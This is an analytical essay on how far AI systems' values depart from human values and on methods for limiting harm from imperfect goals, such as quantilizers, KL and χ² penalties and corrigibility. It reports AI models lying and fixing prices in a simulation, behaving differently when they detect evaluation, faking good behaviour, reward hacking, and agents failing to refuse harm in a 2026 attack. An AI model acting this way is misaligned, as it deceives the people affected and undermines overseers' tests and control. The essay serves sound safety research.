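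Values also change with circumstances. According to the World Values Survey, people in industrialising countries tend to move from traditional to secular values, and later put more weight on self-expression and less on survival. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the technology and economy of the time may explain this trend. If so, it might not continue in a world where human labour has lost its economic value.

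Answers about power are especially hard to interpret. In one set of American samples, white and mostly middle-class people gave power and achievement the lowest priority of the ten value types, but few of them can have had much power to give up. The behaviour of very rich people provides some evidence about how people act when they do have power. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth wouldn't make people much more generous. Billionaires are still subject to laws and public opinion, though.

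Stated values could also exaggerate the differences between people. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that people who disagree strongly in a survey about whether to endanger one life to save ten might act much more alike if they regularly had to make such decisions as leaders. In that case, people's theories would differ more than the instincts that drive their actions, and the range of human values would be narrower than it looks. Surveys can't settle this, and the few people who have held nearly unlimited power are also a poor guide, because most of them had to want it badly to get it.

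## Where the values of current AI systems lie relative to human values

Psychologists have mapped part of the range of human values, and AI researchers have tried to measure where language models fall relative to it. Some people think a model trained on human writing will end up with roughly human values, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a complicated mix of strange drives.

### What a model learns from human text

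One argument for human-like values predates today's chatbots. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth imagines a simulation of some people that is accurate down to the molecule. The simulation would predict everything they did, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could point to them. A molecular simulation of a forest contains trees in the same sense. Yet neural networks that learn only by prediction often represent "tree" simply, by the activity of a single neuron or a small group of them.

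Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, which is a summary of the information about an object that is relevant far away from it. The position of one molecule in the bark makes no predictable difference to anything across the field, but knowing that the tree is an oak tells you a lot about other oaks. A system with limited capacity benefits from keeping the summary and dropping the rest, so very different systems should arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth expected human values to be part of the natural abstraction "human", and gave a 70% chance that systems trained to predict would represent them simply. He later explained that this figure was about the things people care about and raised it to at least 85%, but he was less sure about values themselves.

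*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob both watch a thousand flips of a biased coin. You can estimate the bias from either half of the flips, and once you know it, one half gives you no more information about the other. If one of Alice's concepts has both properties, and Bob's concepts fully explain the connection between the two halves, then Alice's concept can be worked out from Bob's. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result still holds approximately. But human values may not meet these conditions, since a small sample of someone's behaviour might reveal very little about what she ultimately wants.

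Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that modern networks converge on common representations. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks grow, their representations of pictures and text become more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić retested it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). After correcting the similarity measures for model size, they found much weaker evidence for overall convergence, though different models' representations still tended to place the same items close together. If concepts of value behave the same way, two systems could agree that fraud resembles theft but disagree about futures unlike anything in their training.

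Two networks could also converge on a concept that people lack. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that this is possible because a network's internal state has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. They leave whether trained models use any of the indescribable properties as an empirical question. More usefully, they point out that researchers usually start with a human concept such as deception and look for it inside the model, so finding many human concepts reveals little about what else is there.

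### Understanding values and being moved by them

A model could have an excellent concept of human values and still pursue something else, just as a good con artist understands trust and kindness very well without being trustworthy or kind.

Wentworth thought this second step was much less likely to go well than the first. Developers train the model on some record of what people want, which is only a proxy. He hoped that the model would take a shortcut and use the concept of human values it already had. Suppose raters judge replies correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are random. A model that uses its concept of a good reply will match 90% of the ratings, and no rule can do better. But if the mistakes are systematic, because raters always believe confident falsehoods, a model that learns to produce whatever raters like can match nearly all the ratings, so training will favour that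 model.

The data therefore has to be good enough to point to the right concept but too poor to reveal the raters' habits, and Wentworth warned that such data might not exist. He put the chance of success at about 10% for the whole path, and at 10% to 20% even if the first step worked. He thought the most likely failure was a system that only appears to do what people want.

In language models, knowledge may lead to motivation by another route. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note that a model can't predict a novel or an argument on a forum without keeping track of what each person wants. On their account, the model learns to simulate a huge cast of characters in pre-training, and post-training, which turns it into a chatbot, then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, and many of their examples come from its Claude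 models.

On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. That would explain emergent misalignment, since someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than most people to be malicious. It would also explain why the misalignment disappears when the training data contains the same insecure code but the user asks for it, much as praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting rather than bullying. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

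Some of the characters a model learns from pre-training are AI systems. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips. It seems unlikely that anything in its post-training rewarded that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

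There is also evidence from inside models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in an open model, OLMo-3-7B. For each trait, they averaged the model's internal activity while it wrote text that showed the trait, then subtracted the average for text that showed the opposite. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity as it writes strengthens the trait.

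Such vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The early vectors still worked on the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

These vectors change what the model does rather than only encoding knowledge, which is some evidence that concepts from pre-training can drive behaviour later. The result isn't especially comforting, though, because the evil trait formed quickly and post-training appears to have weakened it rather than removed it. The experiment also covered only four traits, chosen in advance, so it could not have revealed a trait that nobody has named.

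Human-like values aren't necessarily good. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises a different worry, that post-training builds the Assistant from fragments of many speakers and that the result may value things nobody intended. Even if each fragment is human, the combination could be one that no person has ever had, so the system's values could still fall outside the human range.

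### The case for alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the argument from human data in *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. They accept that such training makes an AI system more likely to care about human concepts, but say that "this doesn't help much". By analogy, monkeys at typewriters are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with typos corrected, than the whole of Shakespeare, but they still won't produce that act. In their view, a system's final goal depends on how its many internal forces balance out once it has become much smarter. Those forces may involve human concepts, but they think the system is very unlikely to end up caring about the right things in exactly the right way.

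The comparison relies on premise 3, that anything short of the exact target counts as failure. If a system's values only need to fall within the range of human values, or if it only needs to refuse to seize power, the target is larger and the odds of hitting it might be quite reasonable.

Their main evidence from current systems is in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the same website. Chatbots have encouraged delusions in vulnerable users while seeming to know better, and have continued despite their developers' efforts to stop this. This is a good example of a gap between knowing what is right and being motivated to do it. It is weaker evidence that the chatbots' drives are alien. Raters like to be agreed with, so training on their ratings would be expected to produce flattery, which is a very human fault.

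Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique published by an AI start-up, says the relevant chapter of the book offers almost no empirical research to show that current methods produce alien motives. It argues that a theory of deep learning should predict something about today's systems, because otherwise nobody can test it. It doesn't ask for proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

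Carlsmith is unsure whether the premise about alien drives is true. He gives several reasons for doubt:

- Models learn concepts such as honesty early, before developers shape their motives. Evolution couldn't aim human motives directly at reproductive fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept.
- Researchers often find concepts inside models that people can recognise, though they may simply be finding the ones they look for.
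- Fairly basic training has produced assistants that mostly behave well, including in situations somewhat different from their training.

He also thinks that pessimists treat the evidence inconsistently. In early 2023 a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney threatened users and declared its love for one of them, and many people took this as a sign that alignment was hard. He thinks those people should also take the rarity of similar behavior in later chatbots as a sign that alignment is easier than they thought.

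The messy tangle of circuits behind a model's behaviour doesn't prove much either, because human behaviour also comes from one. The relevant measure is how far the whole system's behaviour departs from a person's. The misbehaviour that Carlsmith knew of in November 2025 mostly served recognisable purposes, and if METR is right about the motive, so did the far more serious attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

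Carlsmith still largely shares the worry. He finds it quite plausible that current models' motives would look very strange if people really understood how the models make decisions. He thinks this partly because of the private reasoning that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, published from a study of scheming models. He found some of it creepy and thought it read like the work of an alien mind, though he calls its interpretation an open question. He expects the strangeness to persist in more powerful systems built in similar ways.

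If there are alien drives, they might belong to the underlying model rather than to the character it plays. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from a "shoggoth" (named after a fictional monster), which has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet, to a model that runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among characters. For example, training a model for user engagement might make it switch to whichever character keeps the user talking, even though none of the characters cares about engagement.

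Post-trained models usually show no sign of a goal outside conversations, which counts against a strong shoggoth. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. There are exceptions, including an experiment with coin flips.

In that experiment, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will do one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. One task is among the model's favourites, and the other is among those it most dislikes, such as planning how to poison a city's water. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result, so the model is predicting the user's words, and a neutral predictor should give each side a probability of about 50%. In one case the model gave 88% to heads, which led to the task it preferred, and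 1% to tails. The bias appeared across fifty versions, with five liked tasks, five disliked ones and both assignments of heads and tails. Before post-training, the model typically stayed near 50%.

The Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest operating-system view. But the preferences are recognisably human, since most people also prefer not to poison a city.

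### Comparing models' answers with people's

The most direct way to compare a model with people is to give it a survey. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. It compared the probability that each of nine models gave to every answer with the share of people who chose that answer, both in the public as a whole and in sixty demographic groups. Models typically differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people.

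The study compares the spread of opinions as well as the average, and at least one model's answers varied much less than people's. That model assigned more than 99% probability to approving of President Biden, while the public was split.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) similarly compared a language model's answers with those of people in different countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from another country, the model gave answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes reflected stereotypes.

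A model can have a mismatch of this kind and still be within the human range. Suppose half of a population answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5. One model always answers 3, and another always answers 1. Santurkar and colleagues measured distance by how much probability has to move and how far. Turning either model's answers into the public's takes an average move of two points, so by that measure both models are equally far from the public, even though only the second holds an opinion that anyone in the population holds.

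Most individual people would give the same answer each time, so a model isn't alien just because its answers vary less than a population's. The low variation does matter for Grace's argument, which depends on AI values being distributed as human values are, because millions of conversations with one model may be more like millions of conversations with one person. The models in these two studies are also several generations old, so the opinions they expressed may not carry over to current systems.

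### Preferences inferred from choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models want rather than what they say about opinion polls. In *Utility Engineering*, they gave models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and made them choose the one they preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance of choosing the first of two outcomes is

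Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the first outcome 84% of the time.

A model that chose at random, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, would fit this formula badly. Larger models fitted it better and had fewer such cycles, so in this respect they were more like utility maximisers. Larger models also had utilities more similar to one another.

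Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Few people would openly endorse either view. But the researchers did not ask a sample of people the same questions, so the result doesn't show how far GPT-4o's preferences are from the human average, or how that distance compares with how much people differ from one another. For politics, they compared the models with politicians, but used a language model to simulate the politicians' preferences.

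Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged this kind of result in *Randomness, Not Representation*. When they repeated the comparison of lives with a no-preference option, neutral answers largely replaced the apparent ranking of nationalities. Forced choices can make consistent tie-breaking look like a strong preference. If a model is indifferent between two groups but always picks the same one when forced to choose, their fitted utilities will be far apart.

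In their wider tests, changing a question's format could alter which culture a model seemed closest to. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues didn't reliably predict its agreement on others, and asking a model to take a culture's point of view had erratic effects.

*Utility Engineering* partly anticipates the objection. It presents each pair to the model in both orders and averages the results, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. It suggests that models often express indifference this way. But averaging doesn't remove a tie-breaking habit that depends on the content of the options. Such a habit could matter in practice, since a system that allocates scarce medical supplies can't always answer that it has no preference.

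The choices also depend on which character the model is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities over 500 tasks to Google's Gemma-3-27B, once with no special instructions and once under each of fifteen one-paragraph persona descriptions. It then grouped the personas by their utilities and picked six spread across the range. A set of fitted utilities may therefore describe only the character the model plays under one prompt.

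### Conversations, tests and actions

Real conversations avoid the artificial wording of a survey. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to identify the values Claude had expressed in 308,210 conversations with users. They found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness and professionalism, each expressed in 23% of the conversations. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%.

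These look like the values of a conscientious employee. The study is a good record of the values the model expresses in conversations with users, but it doesn't compare the model with a human population. People who answered strangers' questions all day might express much the same values, whatever they cared about at home. Where the model adopts the user's values, the variation in what it expresses comes partly from differences among users.

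Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for their human baseline and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well be better at telling the two apart.

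Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it added a certain kind of note to its code only during evaluations. The model then added these notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Because the researchers trained this behaviour deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often models behave differently in tests without such training. It does show that good behaviour in a test the model can recognise is limited evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

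Stated values may also fail to predict actions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or went against those values, in situations covering twelve cultures and eleven social topics. The models' choices often didn't match their stated values. People show the same gap, so it doesn't by itself put a model outside the human range. The models also only chose between written descriptions of actions and didn't carry them out.

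Simulations come closer to showing how a model acts. When told to run a simulated business for maximum profit, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Many people have done the same, so this behaviour is human-like in a sense, but one would hardly expect it from a list of values headed by helpfulness and professionalism.

### Unfamiliar situations and great power

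Surveys reveal little about the values that nearly everyone shares, and adding questions about them wouldn't help much. A system that knew people need breathable air but didn't care would still give the right answer. A useful test would put the system in a situation where caring and merely knowing lead to different actions, without it realising that it was being tested. Such a test would be hard to create for actions that affect the whole world.

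The persona model implies that in a new situation the Assistant will do whatever the language model predicts such a character would do. This is reassuring when the situation resembles something people have written about. But human writing contains few characters with the power to reshape a planet, and many of those are tyrants, angry gods or rogue machines. It also contains few characters with some of the traits developers want, such as comfort with being switched off or working alongside thousands of copies of oneself. Marks and colleagues suggest adding such characters to the training text.

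Even if the Assistant's values are human-like, these measurements can't show what it would do with great power, just as surveys can't show what people would do with it. Mazeika and colleagues also found that large models resemble one another in their values. If systems from competing companies have nearly the same values, sharing power among them would do little to spread the risk.

Training methods may also weaken the link with human text. Randomly initialized networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so a system can pursue goals without a human character. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to a human character, especially if the tasks were unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. They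 hadn't noticed the persona model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they find it plausible that it will.

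## Limiting the harm from a goal that is somewhat wrong

Nobody can yet say how far a trained system's values are from people's, and heavier training may push them further away. Developers can still limit the damage without closing that distance, for example by keeping the system's behaviour near a base distribution (the behaviour from which optimisation starts, often imitated from people). If people rarely cause a disaster when doing a task, a system that departs only slightly from their behaviour should rarely cause one either. How well this works depends on what counts as a slight departure.

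### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose the most profitable plan it could find, whereas a quantilizer chooses at random among the better plans that a person might have come up with.

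It works as follows, for some fraction q:

1. Start with a base distribution that gives each action a the probability D(a).
2. Rank the actions by their proxy score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a share q of the base probability, and drop the rest.
4. Pick one of those at random, in the same proportions as in the base.

With q = 1, this simply imitates the base. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that the base ever takes.

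The safety guarantee follows from step 4. Dropping the other actions makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely as before, so its new probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

average cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The last sum is the average cost under the base distribution. If the base causes a disaster once in a million actions and q = 0.01, the risk is at most 100 in a million. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1% by proxy score. A maximiser with the same proxy might cause the disaster every time. The bound also covers costs that nobody has thought of, since q is the only thing the designer has to set.

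*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains why no other method gets a higher average proxy score under the same cap. If no action may become more than 100 times as likely as it was, the average is highest when the highest-scoring action gets as much probability as the cap allows, then the second highest, and so on until the probability runs out. The result is a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

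Best-of-n sampling gives similar protection. It keeps one of n ordinary draws from the base, so the reply is at most n times as likely to be a disaster as a single draw.

### How hard a quantilizer should optimise

A smaller q gives a higher proxy score but a weaker guarantee. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats the true value of an action as its proxy score plus a part that the proxy leaves out. If the omitted part is never positive and averages −k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

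In the table, base proxy scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k is 0.01.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best at a moderate q of about 0.02. In practice, designers can't look up the right q because they don't know k.

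The guarantee also fails if the hidden part can be a large benefit. Suppose half the base actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and half have −1,000. The average is zero, so the base looks safe, but the quantilizer might keep only the bad half. Carey proves that if hidden values have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If they have a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

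Carey also tested learned quantilizers on three simple tasks with flawed rewards. In the hopping task, a simulated robot earned reward for leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and travel far. The optimiser leaned forward and fell over. In the pinball task, the player scored by trapping the ball between two bumpers forever, which the true reward penalised. The quantilizers beat the optimiser on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on pinball and on the third task, driving a car out of a valley.

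The theoretical guarantee covered only the pinball task, and it applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas these systems learned from recordings of people playing. There were 380 recordings for pinball, so the top 1% is about four games. A small q therefore needs a lot of data about how the base behaves.

### What quantilizers cannot do

The risk accumulates with repeated use. If each action has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a disaster, a system that takes 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with about 1% for the base.

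The risk also depends on whether the system quantilizes whole plans or single steps. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row, each of which people take one time in a hundred, so the base risk is one in a million. A quantilizer that picks whole plans with q = 0.01 raises this to at most one in ten thousand. One that picks each step separately with the same q might take the unusual step every time, which makes the disaster certain. Picking whole plans is safer, but it applies much less optimisation to each step.

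The base distribution must also be very safe. If it causes a disaster once in a thousand actions, the bound on the risk for q = 0.01 is 10%. If it does so once in a hundred, the bound is 100%, which gives no protection. It takes about three million test actions without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that a risk is below one in a million. A language model's base distribution may be less safe than the people it imitates, because the model has also learned to write characters such as tyrants and rogue machines.

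The most serious drawback is that the cap applies to successes too. If people find a cure for a disease in one attempt in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million attempts. It can never do anything that the base never does. That may be acceptable for routine work, but much of the appeal of very capable systems is that they could do things people can't.

### KL and χ² penalties

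Developers training on human feedback usually penalise KL divergence instead. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, from its base. But another system limited to 6.6 bits may be far more dangerous, because KL divergence uses logarithms, so even an enormous increase in the chance of a rare action adds little to the divergence.

Another measure, χ² divergence (pronounced "kai squared"), counts such increases much more heavily:

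χ² = average over the base of (Q(a)/D(a) − 1)².

For the same quantilizer it is 1/q − 1 = 99. All three limits are just loose enough to permit that quantilizer. The table shows how high each limit lets the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster rise.

| Limit | Highest chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |
| χ² of at most 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence of at most 6.6 bits | 38% |

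In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that a KL limit can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A system could behave like the base model 999 times in a thousand and once pick an outcome with an error above a million. This raises its average proxy score by more than 1,000, but its KL divergence is less than 0.06 bits. If it instead picks an outcome with an error above ten billion once in 100,000 times, the score rises by more than 100,000 and the divergence falls below 0.001 bits. The proxy score can therefore rise without limit while the KL penalty stays close to zero.

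As in the tail model, errors that are independent of true value make this optimisation useless rather than harmful. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured gave scores mostly close to a bell curve, so heavy tails may not be why KL penalties fail today. But the proof means that a low KL divergence does not by itself guarantee a good outcome.

A χ² penalty would catch both of these systems. The χ² divergence of the first is about a trillion. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies*, use this measure to derive a lower bound on the true value. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true value under the base, and measure gains over the base in standard deviations. Then

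true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The bound follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. One is r times the true value, and the other is √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true value under the base. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in behaviour can raise the average remainder by at most √χ², so the remainder adds at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² to the proxy gain. The true value must contribute at least the rest.

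Stronger optimisation requires a higher correlation, r. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, choosing from the top half gives a χ² of 1, and the bound guarantees some true gain if r is above about 0.60. For the top 1%, r has to be above about 0.96.

In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often a system reaches each state and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions chosen in each state. A driver who steers very slightly to the left at every moment makes almost normal choices but soon ends up in a ditch, which rarely happens to normal drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their method prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and training on human feedback.

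But the looseness of KL penalties is also useful. Making a brilliant one-in-a-billion answer certain requires about 30 bits of KL divergence, but a χ² divergence of about a billion. A χ² limit tight enough to rule out rare disasters therefore also rules out rare discoveries.

### The right amount of optimisation

Marklund and colleagues prove that optimising a poor proxy a little can be worthwhile even when full optimisation would be unsafe. Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that chooses a mixture of policies to maximise

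pressure × average proxy score − KL divergence from the base.

The base here is an even mixture of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences. According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of pressure will make the agent do better than any of these policies. The theorem requires only that some of them may turn out to be better than others.

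At very low optimization pressure, the agent shifts probability towards each policy in proportion to how far its proxy score is above average. This raises the true value as long as proxy score and true value are positively correlated, even if only slightly. A few badly overrated policies do little harm at first, because the agent still rarely picks them.

Suppose there are 1,000 policies, of which 500 are worth 1 and 499 are worth 0, and the proxy scores all of these correctly. The remaining policy is worth −10, but the proxy gives it a score of 3. Choosing a policy uniformly at random gives an average value of 0.49. At a pressure of 1, the average rises to 0.62. At 2, it falls to −0.07, and at 5 it is −9.8, because the agent now nearly always picks the worst policy.

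The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right pressure, and the gain it guarantees may be tiny. A developer who raised the pressure until something went wrong would need the first failure to be survivable. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a system's capabilities limits what it can achieve, and regard finding a method without this drawback as an important open problem.

### Systems that turn down harmful actions

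Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he published his essay in November 2025, would limit the harm by restricting what the AI is willing to do. He borrows two terms from Yudkowsky. A "sovereign" AI has values so good that people can let it optimise the whole future without being able to correct it. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect values but follows instructions and doesn't resist correction or seize power. He thinks only a sovereign needs values that are almost exactly right.

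Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between judging actions and judging outcomes. A system that wanted as few lies as possible in the world might tell one lie now to prevent five later. A system that refuses to lie would not tell that lie, even if it foresaw that refusing would lead it to tell five later. Carlsmith wants systems to refuse to seize power in the same way, whatever it might achieve. They could still pursue long-term results, but only because someone had instructed them to.

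Suppose a system has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. A system that filled the universe with schmonesty might produce something people would find worthless. But a system that only uses the concept to reject dishonest plans needs it to give the right answer only in the situations the system meets. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy in practice.

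Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs, which is easier than producing the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it makes mistakes no person would. And if a system did try to choose the most schmonest action, the result might be odd but wouldn't necessarily involve taking over the world. Systems that optimise for long-term outcomes, by contrast, have a reason to seek power whatever outcome they want, so even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take control.

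He concludes that defenders of premise 3 have argued for the wrong kind of fragility. They would need to show that a slightly different rule for rejecting actions, with the same behaviour in training, probably leads to a catastrophic grab for power. He has not seen anyone show this. His argument shifts the burden of proof to them, but it doesn't establish that such rules are robust.

### Ways around the rules

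The main objection is that a system pursuing a difficult goal will look for ways around its rules. If it won't lie, it may say something misleading that doesn't count as a lie. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Carlsmith agrees that a list of forbidden actions won't be enough if a system has very many ways to take over.

The problem also weakens the comparison with photographs, because nobody designs ordinary photographs to fool the classifier. Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of harmful plans. If a system can think of a million harmful plans that would serve its goal, about a thousand will get through. Searching hard for plans that pass the filter puts optimisation pressure on the filter, so extremal Goodhart applies again.

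Carlsmith's partial reply is that if a system pursues its task only because it wants to follow instructions, an error in its concept of following instructions may also weaken its pursuit of the task. A system that becomes less useful in strange situations is easier to deal with than one that keeps pursuing its goal by any means available. This works only if the desire to follow instructions drives the system, and a commenter on the essay doubted that current training would produce this. The commenter expected the system to care mainly about finishing tasks and only superficially about the rules, and to treat an order to stop as another obstacle.

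The rules also need the right weight. If lying counts for 100 points against a plan, the system will lie whenever it expects to gain more than 100 points by doing so. An absolute ban avoids this, but the system may then put all its effort into reducing the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie. Carlsmith prefers a large but finite weight, and accepts that too much weight would make the system overcautious and less useful.

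Apart from any rules it follows, a system has less reason to seize power if what it can get legitimately satisfies its goals fairly well, if it would lose a lot by trying and failing, or if people have blocked most ways of trying. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would have almost no downside for the system, so any ambition at all would be enough to motivate one. This reply is strongest for systems of intermediate ability, since a much more capable system would have more ways to succeed and less to lose from failure.

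### Unfamiliar situations

Developers can't safely test whether a system would turn down a real chance to take over the world. They have to train it where it has no such chance and hope that its good behaviour carries over. In an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith argues that this becomes much easier if developers can first ensure that the system follows instructions in safe situations and isn't faking its good behaviour. He admits that the methods for preventing this faking could easily fail.

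Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers could make the change from training less abrupt. They could increase a system's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, and test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that dangerous situations looked no different from the ones used in training.

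A fast race between companies would leave little time for this. Another commenter pointed out that good behaviour so far may also be weak evidence. A system whose only goal was reward would behave well while it couldn't escape control, and might stop once it could.

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith guessed that if more capable systems followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of the time, people could safely get a great deal of useful work from them, including AI safety research. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence that this level of reliability isn't enough. The approach depends on AI systems refusing harmful actions, and the agents in the attack failed to do so, even though they don't seem to have had an alien vision of the future.

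### Pressure to optimise harder

All of these methods make a system less effective at its task at least some of the time. An agent that won't break the law will generally make less money than one that breaks it and gets away with it. A company that keeps its system close to human behaviour may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously and thinks people will probably choose to build systems that pursue real-world goals tenaciously over long periods.

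He thinks the pressure has limits, though. Customers may want a system that plans over several years, but few need one whose goals extend to every galaxy for the rest of time. Some valuable work, such as watching other AI systems for suspicious behaviour, needs hardly any long-term planning. Customers also want systems that follow instructions, which gives companies a commercial reason to work on making them do so.

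That reason is weaker for harms that fall on other people. A customer will notice if a trading system loses her money, but may not mind if it makes her rich by deceiving somebody else. Carlsmith himself considers it extremely dangerous to rely on systems to turn down power when they are smarter than people and have strange, poorly understood motives. He would use less capable systems of this kind mainly to help find a better method before anyone builds the more capable ones.
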